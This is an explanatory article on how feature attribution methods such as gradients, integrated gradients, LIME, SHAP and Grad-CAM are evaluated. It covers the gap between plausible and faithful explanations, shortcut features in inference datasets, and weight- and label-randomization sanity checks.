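# Testing feature attribution methods against known relevance

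## Feature attribution and what it means to check it

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model in terms of the model's input. Suppose a model predicts a film review's star rating from its text, and it predicts four stars out of five for "The movie was very good." The input features are the words, and a feature attribution is a score, a ranking or a subset that records how much each word mattered to that prediction. For an image, the features would be pixels or patches, and for a table of patient records, they would be columns.

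Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, uses this sentence to illustrate two of the forms. Written as weights, the attribution might give 3 to "good", 1 to "very" and 0 to the other words, so that the weights add up to the four predicted stars. Weights can also be negative, for words that lower the score. Written as a subset, the attribution is just "very" and "good", with no amounts. A ranking would put "good" first, "very" second and the other three words tied for last. Weights can be converted into a ranking, and a ranking into a subset by choosing a cut-off, but neither conversion can be reversed. Converting weights into a ranking also requires choosing what to rank by, because a strongly negative weight belongs at the top of a ranking by influence but at the bottom of a ranking by support for the prediction.

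The target model is the model whose predictions need explaining. An explainer is a method that produces feature attributions for a trained target model without changing it. Some explainers need access to the network's internals, mostly to compute derivatives. Others only feed the model inputs and observe its outputs.

### How the common explainers work

The simplest explainer is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model of the class score, S = w·x + b, where the size of each weight in w is an obvious measure of how much the matching pixel affects the score. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ. Each pixel's attribution is the size of its derivative, which is large when a small change to the pixel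 would change the score a lot. For text, the derivative is with respect to the list of numbers that represents each word inside the model.

Gradient times input multiplies the derivative of the score by the feature's value, xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ. According to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), this approximates how the output would change if the feature were set to zero. Unlike the plain gradient, it gives no credit to a pixel whose value is zero, however sensitive the score is to that pixel.

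Both methods go wrong where the model's output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is the common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so both methods give x no credit, even though x is the only input and increasing it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

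Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the gradients along the way:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets an attribution of ½ × 2 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. The attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

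Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient is computed. Ordinary backpropagation passes a signal back from the output through the layers, and at each ReLU it stops the signal if that unit was inactive for the given input. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, also stop the signal wherever it is negative. The resulting pictures are much sharper but, as Springenberg and colleagues point out, they are no longer gradients of the model's output.

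Grad-CAM works with the last convolutional layer of an image network rather than the pixels. That layer consists of many small grids, or feature maps, each showing where in the image a learned pattern occurs. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) average the gradient of the class score over each map Aᵏ to get a weight αₖ, add up the weighted maps, and keep only the positive part: ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). The result is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells for the networks they discuss, which they stretch over the image.

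LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the network's internals. To explain the target model's score for a review, LIME deletes random sets of words from the review thousands of times and records the model's score for each altered version. It then fits a linear model to those scores, giving more weight to versions close to the original and limiting how many words the linear model may use. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the target model is strongly non-linear even near the original review, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

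*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal effect on the prediction over all orders in which features could be added. Suppose the review model outputs 3 stars for "good" alone, 4 for "very" and "good" together, and 0 otherwise. If "good" comes first, it adds 3 and "very" adds 1. If "very" comes first, it adds nothing and "good" adds 4. The average is therefore 3.5 for "good" and 0.5 for "very". An exact calculation must consider every subset of words, and a review of twenty words has more than a million, so people usually use approximations. Kernel SHAP, the approximation that comes up most here, fits a linear model to deletions much as LIME does, but Lundberg and Lee derive its weights from the Shapley definition, while LIME's are a matter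 of judgement.

L2X returns a subset of the input features. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) train one network to pick k features from each input and a second to reproduce the target model's output from those features, with the rest blanked out. The two networks train together, so the first learns to pick features that are informative about the target model's output. This requires a training run up front, but each explanation then takes a single pass through the first network. The user chooses one k for all inputs, so with k = 10, L2X picks ten words from a review even when the review's score depends on only one.

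These methods are old for the field but still in use. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists deletion, gradients, LIME-style local models and Shapley values among the main ways to score the words of an input, and cites recent work that adapts such methods to language models that generate passages of text.

### Faithful, plausible, correct

Different explainers often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Anyone who relies on an attribution therefore needs a reason to believe it over the others.

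In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating two properties that much of the earlier literature conflated. They distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, regardless of what the model did. They worry about cases like that of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is persuasive but false, the judge may well be worse off than with no explanation. Camburu adds that an unfaithful explanation may also lead people to abandon a reliable model.

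Both properties are also separate from whether the model got the answer right. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model is correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful. If the review in the example was sarcastic, four stars is the wrong prediction, but an attribution to "very" and "good" may still accurately describe how the model arrived at it.

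Ribeiro and colleagues give a real example of the opposite combination. They examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and was right on 94% of held-out posts. For one post, LIME put the weight on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The explanation looks absurd but was probably faithful, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so a model could use the word to predict the class. The explanation was useful because it showed that the classifier was right for bad reasons. Someone who judged explainers by how sensible their output looked would have counted it against LIME.

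### Rejecting an explainer without being able to certify one

Measuring faithfulness directly would require comparing the attribution with what the target model relied on, but people use an explainer because they don't know what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that humans cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". For the same reason, annotators cannot provide the correct answers. They can mark the words that they think justify a rating, but this gives information about the review and the annotators rather than the model. Six years later, Sun similarly writes that the decision process is not directly observable, that researchers rely on proxies with different assumptions, and that faithfulness remains an open validation problem.

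"Not observable" here means that there is no agreed way to get from the network's operations to a statement such as "the model relied on this word and not on that one". The operations themselves can be observed, since anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and follow every multiplication. But as Camburu notes, offering the full chain of operations as the explanation would be of no use to a human.

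A strange-looking attribution may come from a fault in the explainer, strange behaviour in the model, or an artefact the experimenters produced by altering the input. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test to tell these apart, so they turned to axioms, which are properties that one can prove of a method, such as completeness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is the only method with certain properties. They supply four sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of methods. Even so, a method can satisfy completeness, meaning that its attributions add up to the right total, and still assign them to the wrong features.

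The remaining option is to test explainers where ground-truth relevance is available. This is knowledge of which features the target model did or did not rely on, obtained independently of the explainer. Even partial knowledge can be useful. If we knew that the review model ignores the word "movie", we could tell that an explainer that ranks "movie" first is wrong about that prediction, even without the complete correct ranking.

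Such a test is a sanity check, which a sound explainer must pass but an unsound one may pass too. For example, an "explainer" that never consults the target model and simply looks up each word in a list of opinion words would pass, because it would rank "good" at the top and "movie" at the bottom. Jacovi and Goldberg note that one counterexample is enough to show that a method is not always faithful, while proving that it is always faithful could require checking every possible input.

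It is less clear how much a failure should count against an explainer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) write that if an explanation stays the same under changes to the model or data that ought to matter for the task, "we can safely reject the method". Jacovi and Goldberg are wary of verdicts based on isolated counterexamples. Every explanation simplifies, so every method will fail somewhere, and they would rather know how faithful a method is, on which models and which inputs. The two positions are compatible if we distinguish between kinds of failure. An explainer whose output does not depend on what the model has learned is useless for debugging that model, but one that gets a word wrong in one review out of a hundred may be good enough for some purposes, and its error rate is then the relevant measure.

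Researchers use five main sources of evidence to check feature attributions. In a randomization test, they scramble the target model's weights or its training labels and see whether the explanations change. They use a selector-predictor model, in which one module picks some words and a second predicts from those words alone, to identify words that a prediction did not depend on. They plant a clue in the training data that any accurate model has to use, and see whether the explainer finds it. They set a model's workings by hand so that they know in advance which features it uses. And they delete or alter the parts of the input that an explainer ranks highly, and measure how much the prediction changes.

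## Why an explanation that looks right may be wrong

Researchers often judge an explainer by whether it highlights the features that a sensible model would use. The argument behind this has three steps:

1. The target model is accurate, so it uses sensible features.
2. The explainer highlights sensible features.
3. So the explainer is right about the model.

*Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia et al., 2019) lists "assuming a reasonable behavior" among the common ways of evaluating explainers. In sentiment analysis, for example, researchers expect a good model to rely on adjectives and adverbs that agree with the predicted sentiment, and they credit an explainer for pointing to them. This argument is weak because accurate models may use bad features, and an explainer may show good features without having found them in the model.

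### Accurate models that use the wrong features

The clearest evidence against the first step comes from natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, a large dataset for the task, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

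In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be impossible without the premise, yet the classifier labeled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it labeled about 53% correctly, against a baseline of 35%.

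The classifier could do this because the crowd workers had taken shortcuts. To contradict a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Words like "nobody", "no" and "never" were strong signs of contradiction in general, and so was "sleeping", which contradicts any activity. Entailed hypotheses tended to contain generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors", and neutral ones added details like "tall" or "sad".

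This shows that a model could do well on SNLI for bad reasons, but not that the leading models did. To check, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test set into easy pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the artefacts. The gap probably overstates this reliance somewhat, since easy pairs also contain real inferences (a dog is in fact an animal). A model that ignored the premise would not get 72.7% on the hard pairs, so most likely the models used the premise for some predictions and the shortcuts for others. The first step therefore fails, because a feature attribution concerns a single prediction, and overall accuracy doesn't reveal whether the model used the premise or a shortcut for that prediction.

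The problem extends beyond SNLI. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study by Poliak and colleagues in which hypothesis-only models beat the most-common-label baseline on six of ten inference datasets. Replacing the crowd workers with a language model does not solve the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), two hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI scored 64% and 72% on SNLI, but 82% and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that a hypothesis-only model relied on "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" to predict contradiction.

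Suppose a model labels the bamboo pair a contradiction because of the word "not". A faithful explainer would highlight "not" and nothing in the premise. The explainer would look broken to someone who knows that a contradiction is a relation between two sentences.

### Explainers that look sensible without the model

The second weak point is inferring that an explanation is faithful because it looks sensible. The word-list "explainer" from the previous section, which looks up opinion words and never uses the model, would satisfy most readers of film reviews. Some real methods produce image maps that resemble the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained model either.

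The way researchers developed the early image methods may have made this more likely. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, recounts that they compared successive gradient methods mostly by eye. The paper that introduced SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, said that there was no ground truth for a quantitative evaluation and that it followed earlier work in judging the maps visually. If researchers keep the methods that produce the clearest pictures, they are selecting for plausibility, and the explanations may or may not be faithful.

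The target model may or may not use sensible features, and the explainer may or may not be faithful, which gives four cases. The table shows what happens in each case if a human judge accepts only explainers whose output looks sensible.

| | Faithful explainer | Unfaithful explainer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uses sensible features** | Output looks sensible. The judge rightly accepts the explainer. | If the output looks sensible, the judge wrongly accepts the explainer. If it looks odd, the judge rightly rejects it. |
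| **Model uses odd features** | Output looks odd. The judge wrongly rejects the explainer. | If the output looks sensible, the judge wrongly accepts the explainer and probably trusts the model too. If it looks odd, the judge rightly rejects the explainer, though only by luck. |

LIME's explanation of the atheism classifier, which gives weight to "Posting" and "Host", belongs in the bottom left. The worst outcome is in the bottom right, where the model is faulty but the explanation looks sensible, so the person checking the model misses the fault.

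### How much a plausible output counts

A plausible output is evidence for faithfulness only if a faithful explainer would produce one more often than the alternative would. The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that a faithful explainer's output looks plausible for 80% of reviews, because the target model uses odd features for the other 20%. A second explainer ignores the model and highlights sentiment words, and its output looks plausible 95% of the time. Someone has one of these two explainers and thinks that each is equally likely. After one plausible output, the probability that it is the faithful one is

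(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46

The plausible output is slight evidence against faithfulness. Ten plausible outputs in a row would lower the probability that the explainer is faithful from 0.5 to about 0.15, if we treat them as independent. A single odd-looking output would raise it from 0.5 to 0.8, because the faithful explainer produces such outputs four times as often as the unfaithful one.

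How much a plausible output tells us depends on what the alternative to a faithful explainer is. Suppose a faithful explainer's output looks plausible 80% of the time, while the alternative has a bug and outputs noise that looks plausible only 20% of the time. A single plausible output then raises the probability of faithfulness from 0.5 to 0.8. Plausibility is therefore decent evidence that an explainer isn't producing noise, but it can't distinguish a faithful explainer from one that picks sensible features regardless of what the model uses. In practice, nobody knows the 80% figure, because it depends on how often the model uses sensible features.

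### Evaluations that relied on plausibility

**Crowd ratings.** Camburu and colleagues cite the original SHAP and L2X papers as examples of evaluations in which crowd workers check whether the highlighted features agree with the model's prediction. They object that even highly accurate networks may rely on surprising artefacts. In one beer review, L2X missed "gorgeous", the only relevant word the model had used, and selected words that human raters could well have accepted. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, similarly writes that participants' ratings capture persuasiveness.

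Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, used subject-verb agreement to test explanation methods without human annotation. They trained four recurrent networks to read the beginning of a Wikipedia sentence and predict whether the next word, a verb, would be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above [encourages]", the verb is singular because "link" is. When a network predicted correctly, they counted a hit for the explanation method if it gave the highest relevance to the subject.

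Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units according to their contributions. It scored 86% to 91% on the four networks. The better versions of LIMSSE, a relative of LIME that samples short stretches of text, scored 62% to 67%. A baseline that always chose the last word before the verb scored 66% to 67%, so the subject comes directly before the verb in about two thirds of these sentences.

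Camburu and colleagues object that the test assumes the network must be using the subject. Poerner and colleagues concede that there are exceptions. In "few if any events in history [are]", the word "few" is a reasonable clue that the verb is plural, but an explainer that correctly reported that the network used it would be marked wrong. Poerner and colleagues argue that such cases make the absolute scores unreliable but leave comparisons between explainers valid. That is true only if the exceptions lower every explainer's score by about the same amount, but they should lower the scores of the most faithful explainers the most.

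The test still has some value, because it is hard to predict the verb in long sentences without finding the subject. LIMSSE's low score is also believable without any assumptions about the network, because LIMSSE sampled at most six words at a time and so could not discover a connection between words further apart than that.

The same paper contains a good argument against using human intuition as a standard. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in a corpus of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in the electronics group, so a topic classifier probably learns to associate it with electronics. LRP marked the name as relevant, but the human annotator did not.

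For images, the usual test of this kind is the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. An explainer produces a heat map for a category such as "dog" and scores a hit if the brightest point falls within a box or outline that people drew around a dog. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 15-pixel margin and averaged accuracy over categories.

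They also reported the score for always pointing at the centre of the image, which requires no model. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photo collection, this scored 69.5%. On one of the networks they tested, LRP scored 68.1%, the plain gradient 78.6% and their own best method 78.7%. The difference between their method and the centre was larger on a harder subset, where the objects were small and shared the image with other categories. Their method scored 61.7% on this subset, and the centre scored 42.6%.

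Zhang and colleagues used the game to measure how well a map locates objects. A box is a fair standard for that, but a poor one for faithfulness. One of their examples of failure is a map for "sink" that points at the faucet, which they attribute to sinks and faucets often appearing together. If the network did use the faucet to recognise sinks, the map was correct even though it counted as a failure in the game.

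*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) states the assumption behind such scores, that the model uses the object and not its surroundings. Researchers still use the pointing game, though more carefully. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports it alongside deletion tests and a weight-randomization test, and warns that a map can be well placed without being faithful, or the reverse.

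In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) collected seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the correct answer, known as rationales. According to *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), annotators for one of these datasets, a set of commonsense questions called CoS-E, were told to highlight the words that justify the true answer.

Annotation rules sometimes make it impossible for a faithful explanation to match the human rationales fully. ERASER includes rationales for SNLI, for which annotators had to mark at least one word in the premise of each entailment pair. If a model predicts entailment from the hypothesis alone, a faithful explanation of its prediction won't include those premise words.

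DeYoung and colleagues treated agreement with human rationales as a measure of plausibility only, so they also reported comprehensiveness, which is how far the model's confidence in its prediction falls after removing the words the explainer ranked highest. They compared LIME with attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that control how much each position in the text contributes to the next stage. They also included random word scores as a baseline. The results for three of the datasets are below, and higher is better in both columns.

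| Dataset | Word scores from | Agreement with humans | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | Attention | 0.606 | 0.080 |
| | LIME | 0.544 | 0.223 |
| | Random | 0.594 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI (SNLI with rationales) | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 |
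| | Random | 0.357 | 0.081 |

Attention agreed with humans better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all seven. The contrast was most striking on the commonsense questions, where LIME agreed with humans less than random scores did. Yet removing LIME's top words reduced the model's confidence about three times as much as removing random words. Someone who chose an explainer by its agreement with humans would have chosen attention, even though removing its top words reduced confidence hardly more than removing random ones. Comprehensiveness is also imperfect, because a text with missing words is an unusual input, but it at least depends on what the model does.

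### Recent studies that measure both

Reviewers now treat the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness as standard. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, reports that researchers typically use human-annotated datasets to test plausibility rather than faithfulness. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, scores the two with separate metrics.

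Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, applied both kinds of measure to four open-weight language models. They asked each model to classify a text and then pick out the words that supported its answer, which they call a self-explanation. They measured plausibility as agreement with human rationales, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for short English film reviews, between 0.12 and 0.48 for news articles about forced labour, and between 0.12 and 0.24 for claims about climate change. The human annotators of the climate claims agreed with each other at only 0.36, so the models' scores on those claims are less poor than they look.

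To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked words in the reviews and news articles and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer fell. Masking the words from self-explanations caused the steepest fall, especially over the first 5% to 10% of words masked, and these words did at least as well as those humans had chosen. Two attribution methods, LRP and gradient times input, generally did worse. They often gave the most weight to tokens that no annotator would mark, such as the special token at the start of the input, or names like "Reuters" and "CNN" in news articles.

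I put little weight on the gap between self-explanations and attributions, because the comparison favoured the self-explanations. Brandl and Eberle sorted the self-explained words by searching for the order that lowered the model's preference fastest, while the attribution methods used their own rankings. In random order, the self-explained words had a much weaker effect.

By contrast, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Fayyaz and colleagues in which feature attributions were more faithful than self-explanations and closer to human rationales. The findings may conflict partly because of how faithfulness is measured. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that different measures of faithfulness give conflicting results.

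### What plausibility is good for

Plausibility still matters because people have to be able to use an explanation. If an attribution gives most of its weight to an invisible marker at the start of the input, a reader learns little about why a news article counts as evidence of forced labour, even if the network depends on that marker.

A plausible explanation is also some evidence that the model uses the highlighted object, if the explainer could only have found that object through the model. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) accepts that the pointing game should not be the main criterion, but argues that the high scores of existing methods are evidence that classifiers largely use the objects. This seems right for small objects in crowded scenes, such as stop signs or frisbees, where pointing at the centre does badly and the explainer's only information about the objects comes from the model.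 It is much less convincing for a large dog in the middle of a photo, because pointing at the centre would also find the dog.

A mismatch with human expectations can also expose a bad model, if there is independent evidence that the explainer is reliable. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) suggests combining the pointing game with a test that alters the image to check whether the highlighted regions matter to the classifier. If a map fails the pointing game but passes the alteration test, the classifier has probably learned an effective but counterintuitive way of recognising the object. Such a fault is harder to find when nobody knows what to look for, as later experiments with planted clues show.

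Finally, people can help evaluate explainers without judging how sensible the explanations look. Camburu and colleagues describe tests in which participants see some of a model's predictions with explanations, then predict what the model will output for new examples. The better explainer is the one whose explanations help participants predict the model's actual output more accurately. If a model labels sentence pairs as contradictions whenever it sees "not", an explanation that highlights "not" should help people predict its mistakes, while a more sensible-looking explanation would mislead them.

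If the model is right 90% of the time, participants in such a test who ignore the explanations and give the correct answer will predict 90% of its outputs, so the informative examples are the ones where the model errs. A faithful explanation may also fail to help because people can't tell how it applies to a new input. The test therefore measures an explanation's usefulness, which depends only partly on faithfulness. Camburu and colleagues consider the test a good proxy for real-world use, but expensive and laborious for complex networks.

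Ambsdorf describes a less laborious method, which replaces the participants with a second model and checks whether the explanations improve that model's predictions. However, this method no longer shows whether the explanations help people.

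## Tests that scramble the model or its labels

If an explainer describes what a model has learned, its output should change when someone destroys that learning. Randomization tests rely on this requirement, which is weaker than having to decide which features ought to matter. Adebayo and colleagues proposed the weight test and the label test for image classifiers.

### How the two tests work

The linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ illustrates the weight test. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so replacing the weights with random numbers also changes the gradient explanation. The word-list "explainer" for film reviews would still highlight "good" whatever the weights were.

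Adebayo and colleagues re-initialised the weights of trained networks, replacing them with small random numbers like those a network has before training. In cascading randomization, they started with the layer nearest the output and worked down towards the input, computing a new map for the same image at each step, until every layer was random. In independent randomization, they re-initialised one layer at a time and kept the others intact, to find out which layers each map depended on. Their largest network was Inception v3, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. They randomized it in 17 blocks. They also used small networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

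For the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network on them. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so the network can only memorise them. They trained it until it got more than 95% of the training images right, although it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They argue that if an explanation of a CT scan stays the same after the diagnoses are assigned at random, it never explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

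Both tests produce two maps of the same image, so the result depends on how one measures their similarity. Adebayo and colleagues used four measures:

- Spearman rank correlation without signs, which ranks the pixels by the size of their scores and correlates the two rankings.
- Spearman rank correlation with signs, which ranks strongly negative pixels at the bottom rather than near the top.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages, variances and covariance of the scores in matching patches of the two maps.
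- The correlation between histograms of gradients, which record the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

### Which methods passed

| Method | After re-initialising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the outline of the object stays | Signs change, but the outline of the object stays |
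| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but the map still highlights most of the digit |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass. Guided backpropagation fails, and so does Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. Both methods produced nearly the same maps no matter how much of the network was randomized, and also when only a single layer was randomized.

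The evidence that Grad-CAM passed is mixed. On Inception v3, its maps scored about as high on SSIM, a measure of similarity, as those of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, which may give any two of them a high SSIM score.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. Their maps of a small bird still showed its shape after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and the maps remained similar to the originals by unsigned correlation, SSIM and gradient histograms. But the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, a change that someone looking at the maps would probably miss.

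Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector to show that a convincing picture proves little. An edge detector is a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, using no network and no training data. Its output looked very similar to some of the maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. An edge detector would draw the same outline of a bird whatever the network, so an outline in a map doesn't show that the network recognised the bird by its outline, though a viewer may conclude that it did.

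### Why some maps barely change

Guided backpropagation discards negative signals at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that the method therefore partly reconstructs the input image, and that this reconstruction is unrelated to the network's decisions. This would explain why people find the maps easier to read than plain gradients and why the maps differ less between classes, since a partial copy of the image has clear outlines whichever class is being explained.

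A different mechanism affects methods that pass relevance back by multiplying it by one matrix per layer. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) prove that if these matrices contain no negative numbers, a long product of them converges to rank 1, which means that its columns become multiples of one another.

Suppose, for example, that each layer uses the matrix with columns (2, 1) and (1, 1). Each column lists how much relevance two pixels receive from one unit above. With a single layer, the first pixel gets twice as much as the second from one unit and the same amount from the other. The product of four such matrices has columns (34, 21) and (21, 13), so the first pixel gets about 1.62 times as much as the second from either unit. Randomizing the later layers may therefore change the total amount of relevance, but not its pattern over the pixels.

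This applies to z⁺, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that uses only positive contributions. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) points out that this doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, whose matrices can contain negative weights. The paper proposes an explanation that covers both methods, based on how closely the map aligns with the input. Under this explanation, the map does change if the new weights destroy the alignment.

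Convolution contributes as well. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter w, which the network slides over the image. It applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

Σₖ Σₗ a₍ᵢ₊ₖ, ⱼ₊ₗ₎ wₖₗ

where k and l run from −1 to 1 and a is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it isn't. In a uniform part of the image, all the nearby ReLUs have the same state, so the gradient is the same at every pixel there. At an edge, some are active and others are not, and the gradient differs from its surroundings. Edges therefore show up in the map even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that deeper networks may behave similarly, but they don't prove it.

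For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the reason is simpler. Both multiply a quantity that depends on the network by one that doesn't, the pixel's value (or its difference from the baseline). If the gradient is random, the product is a noisy copy of the image. In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly measured this effect by multiplying MNIST images by random vectors. The absolute values of two such products had an average rank correlation of 0.42 across the non-black pixels, although the random vectors were unrelated.

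### Dropped signs and shared zeros

Sundararajan and Taly were replying to *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a shorter paper that preceded the final form of the two tests. It reported that explanations of random and trained networks are similar, both visually and quantitatively. For integrated gradients on MNIST, the unsigned rank correlation stayed close to 1 as more of the network was randomized. Sundararajan and Taly attributed this to two choices in the analysis.

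The first was to include black pixels. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients must give a black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the network. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so any two maps of that image agree on nearly 80% of their pixels in advance. If a share z of the scores is zero in both maps, and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation in a large image is

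3z / (1 + z + z²)

This is 0.86 for z = 0.5 and 0.98 for z = 0.8, so one should expect a correlation near 1 from two unrelated networks. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random and levelled off around 0.4, which is about what the shared pixel values produce on their own.

The second choice was to drop the signs, which treats a pixel that counts for "8" like one that counts against it. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to 0.0 even with the black pixels included. Sundararajan and Taly also noted that the attributions of a trained network add up to a large number, while those of a random network add up to almost zero, because the score for the original label has dropped sharply. The usual pictures don't show this difference, because software stretches each map to the full range of brightness.

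Sundararajan and Taly checked only integrated gradients and only MNIST, and they cautioned that they had not shown the method to be trustworthy. In their longer paper, Adebayo and colleagues reported correlations both with and without the signs of the scores, and the signed ones agree with Sundararajan and Taly's. The two sides therefore no longer disagree much about the facts. Integrated gradients depend on the network's weights, but a picture that shows only the size of each score mostly displays the input. Users should keep the signs, and shouldn't take a recognisable digit in the map as evidence that the network has learned anything.

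### When the task makes the maps agree

An MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network responds to the digit at all, a perfectly faithful map of that network will highlight the digit, and so will a faithful map of the trained network. We therefore can't judge the explainer by how similar the two maps are. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) make this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and think it may also apply to ImageNet, where most photographs show one centred object.

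They express the point in the language of causal inference. The task determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which images the researchers explain. It is therefore a confounder, a common cause that distorts the apparent effect of the network on the map. To correct for it, they average over several tasks t that the image x could belong to:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

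Here S(x; M) is the map for image x and model M, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The original weight test is the special case with a single, natural task.

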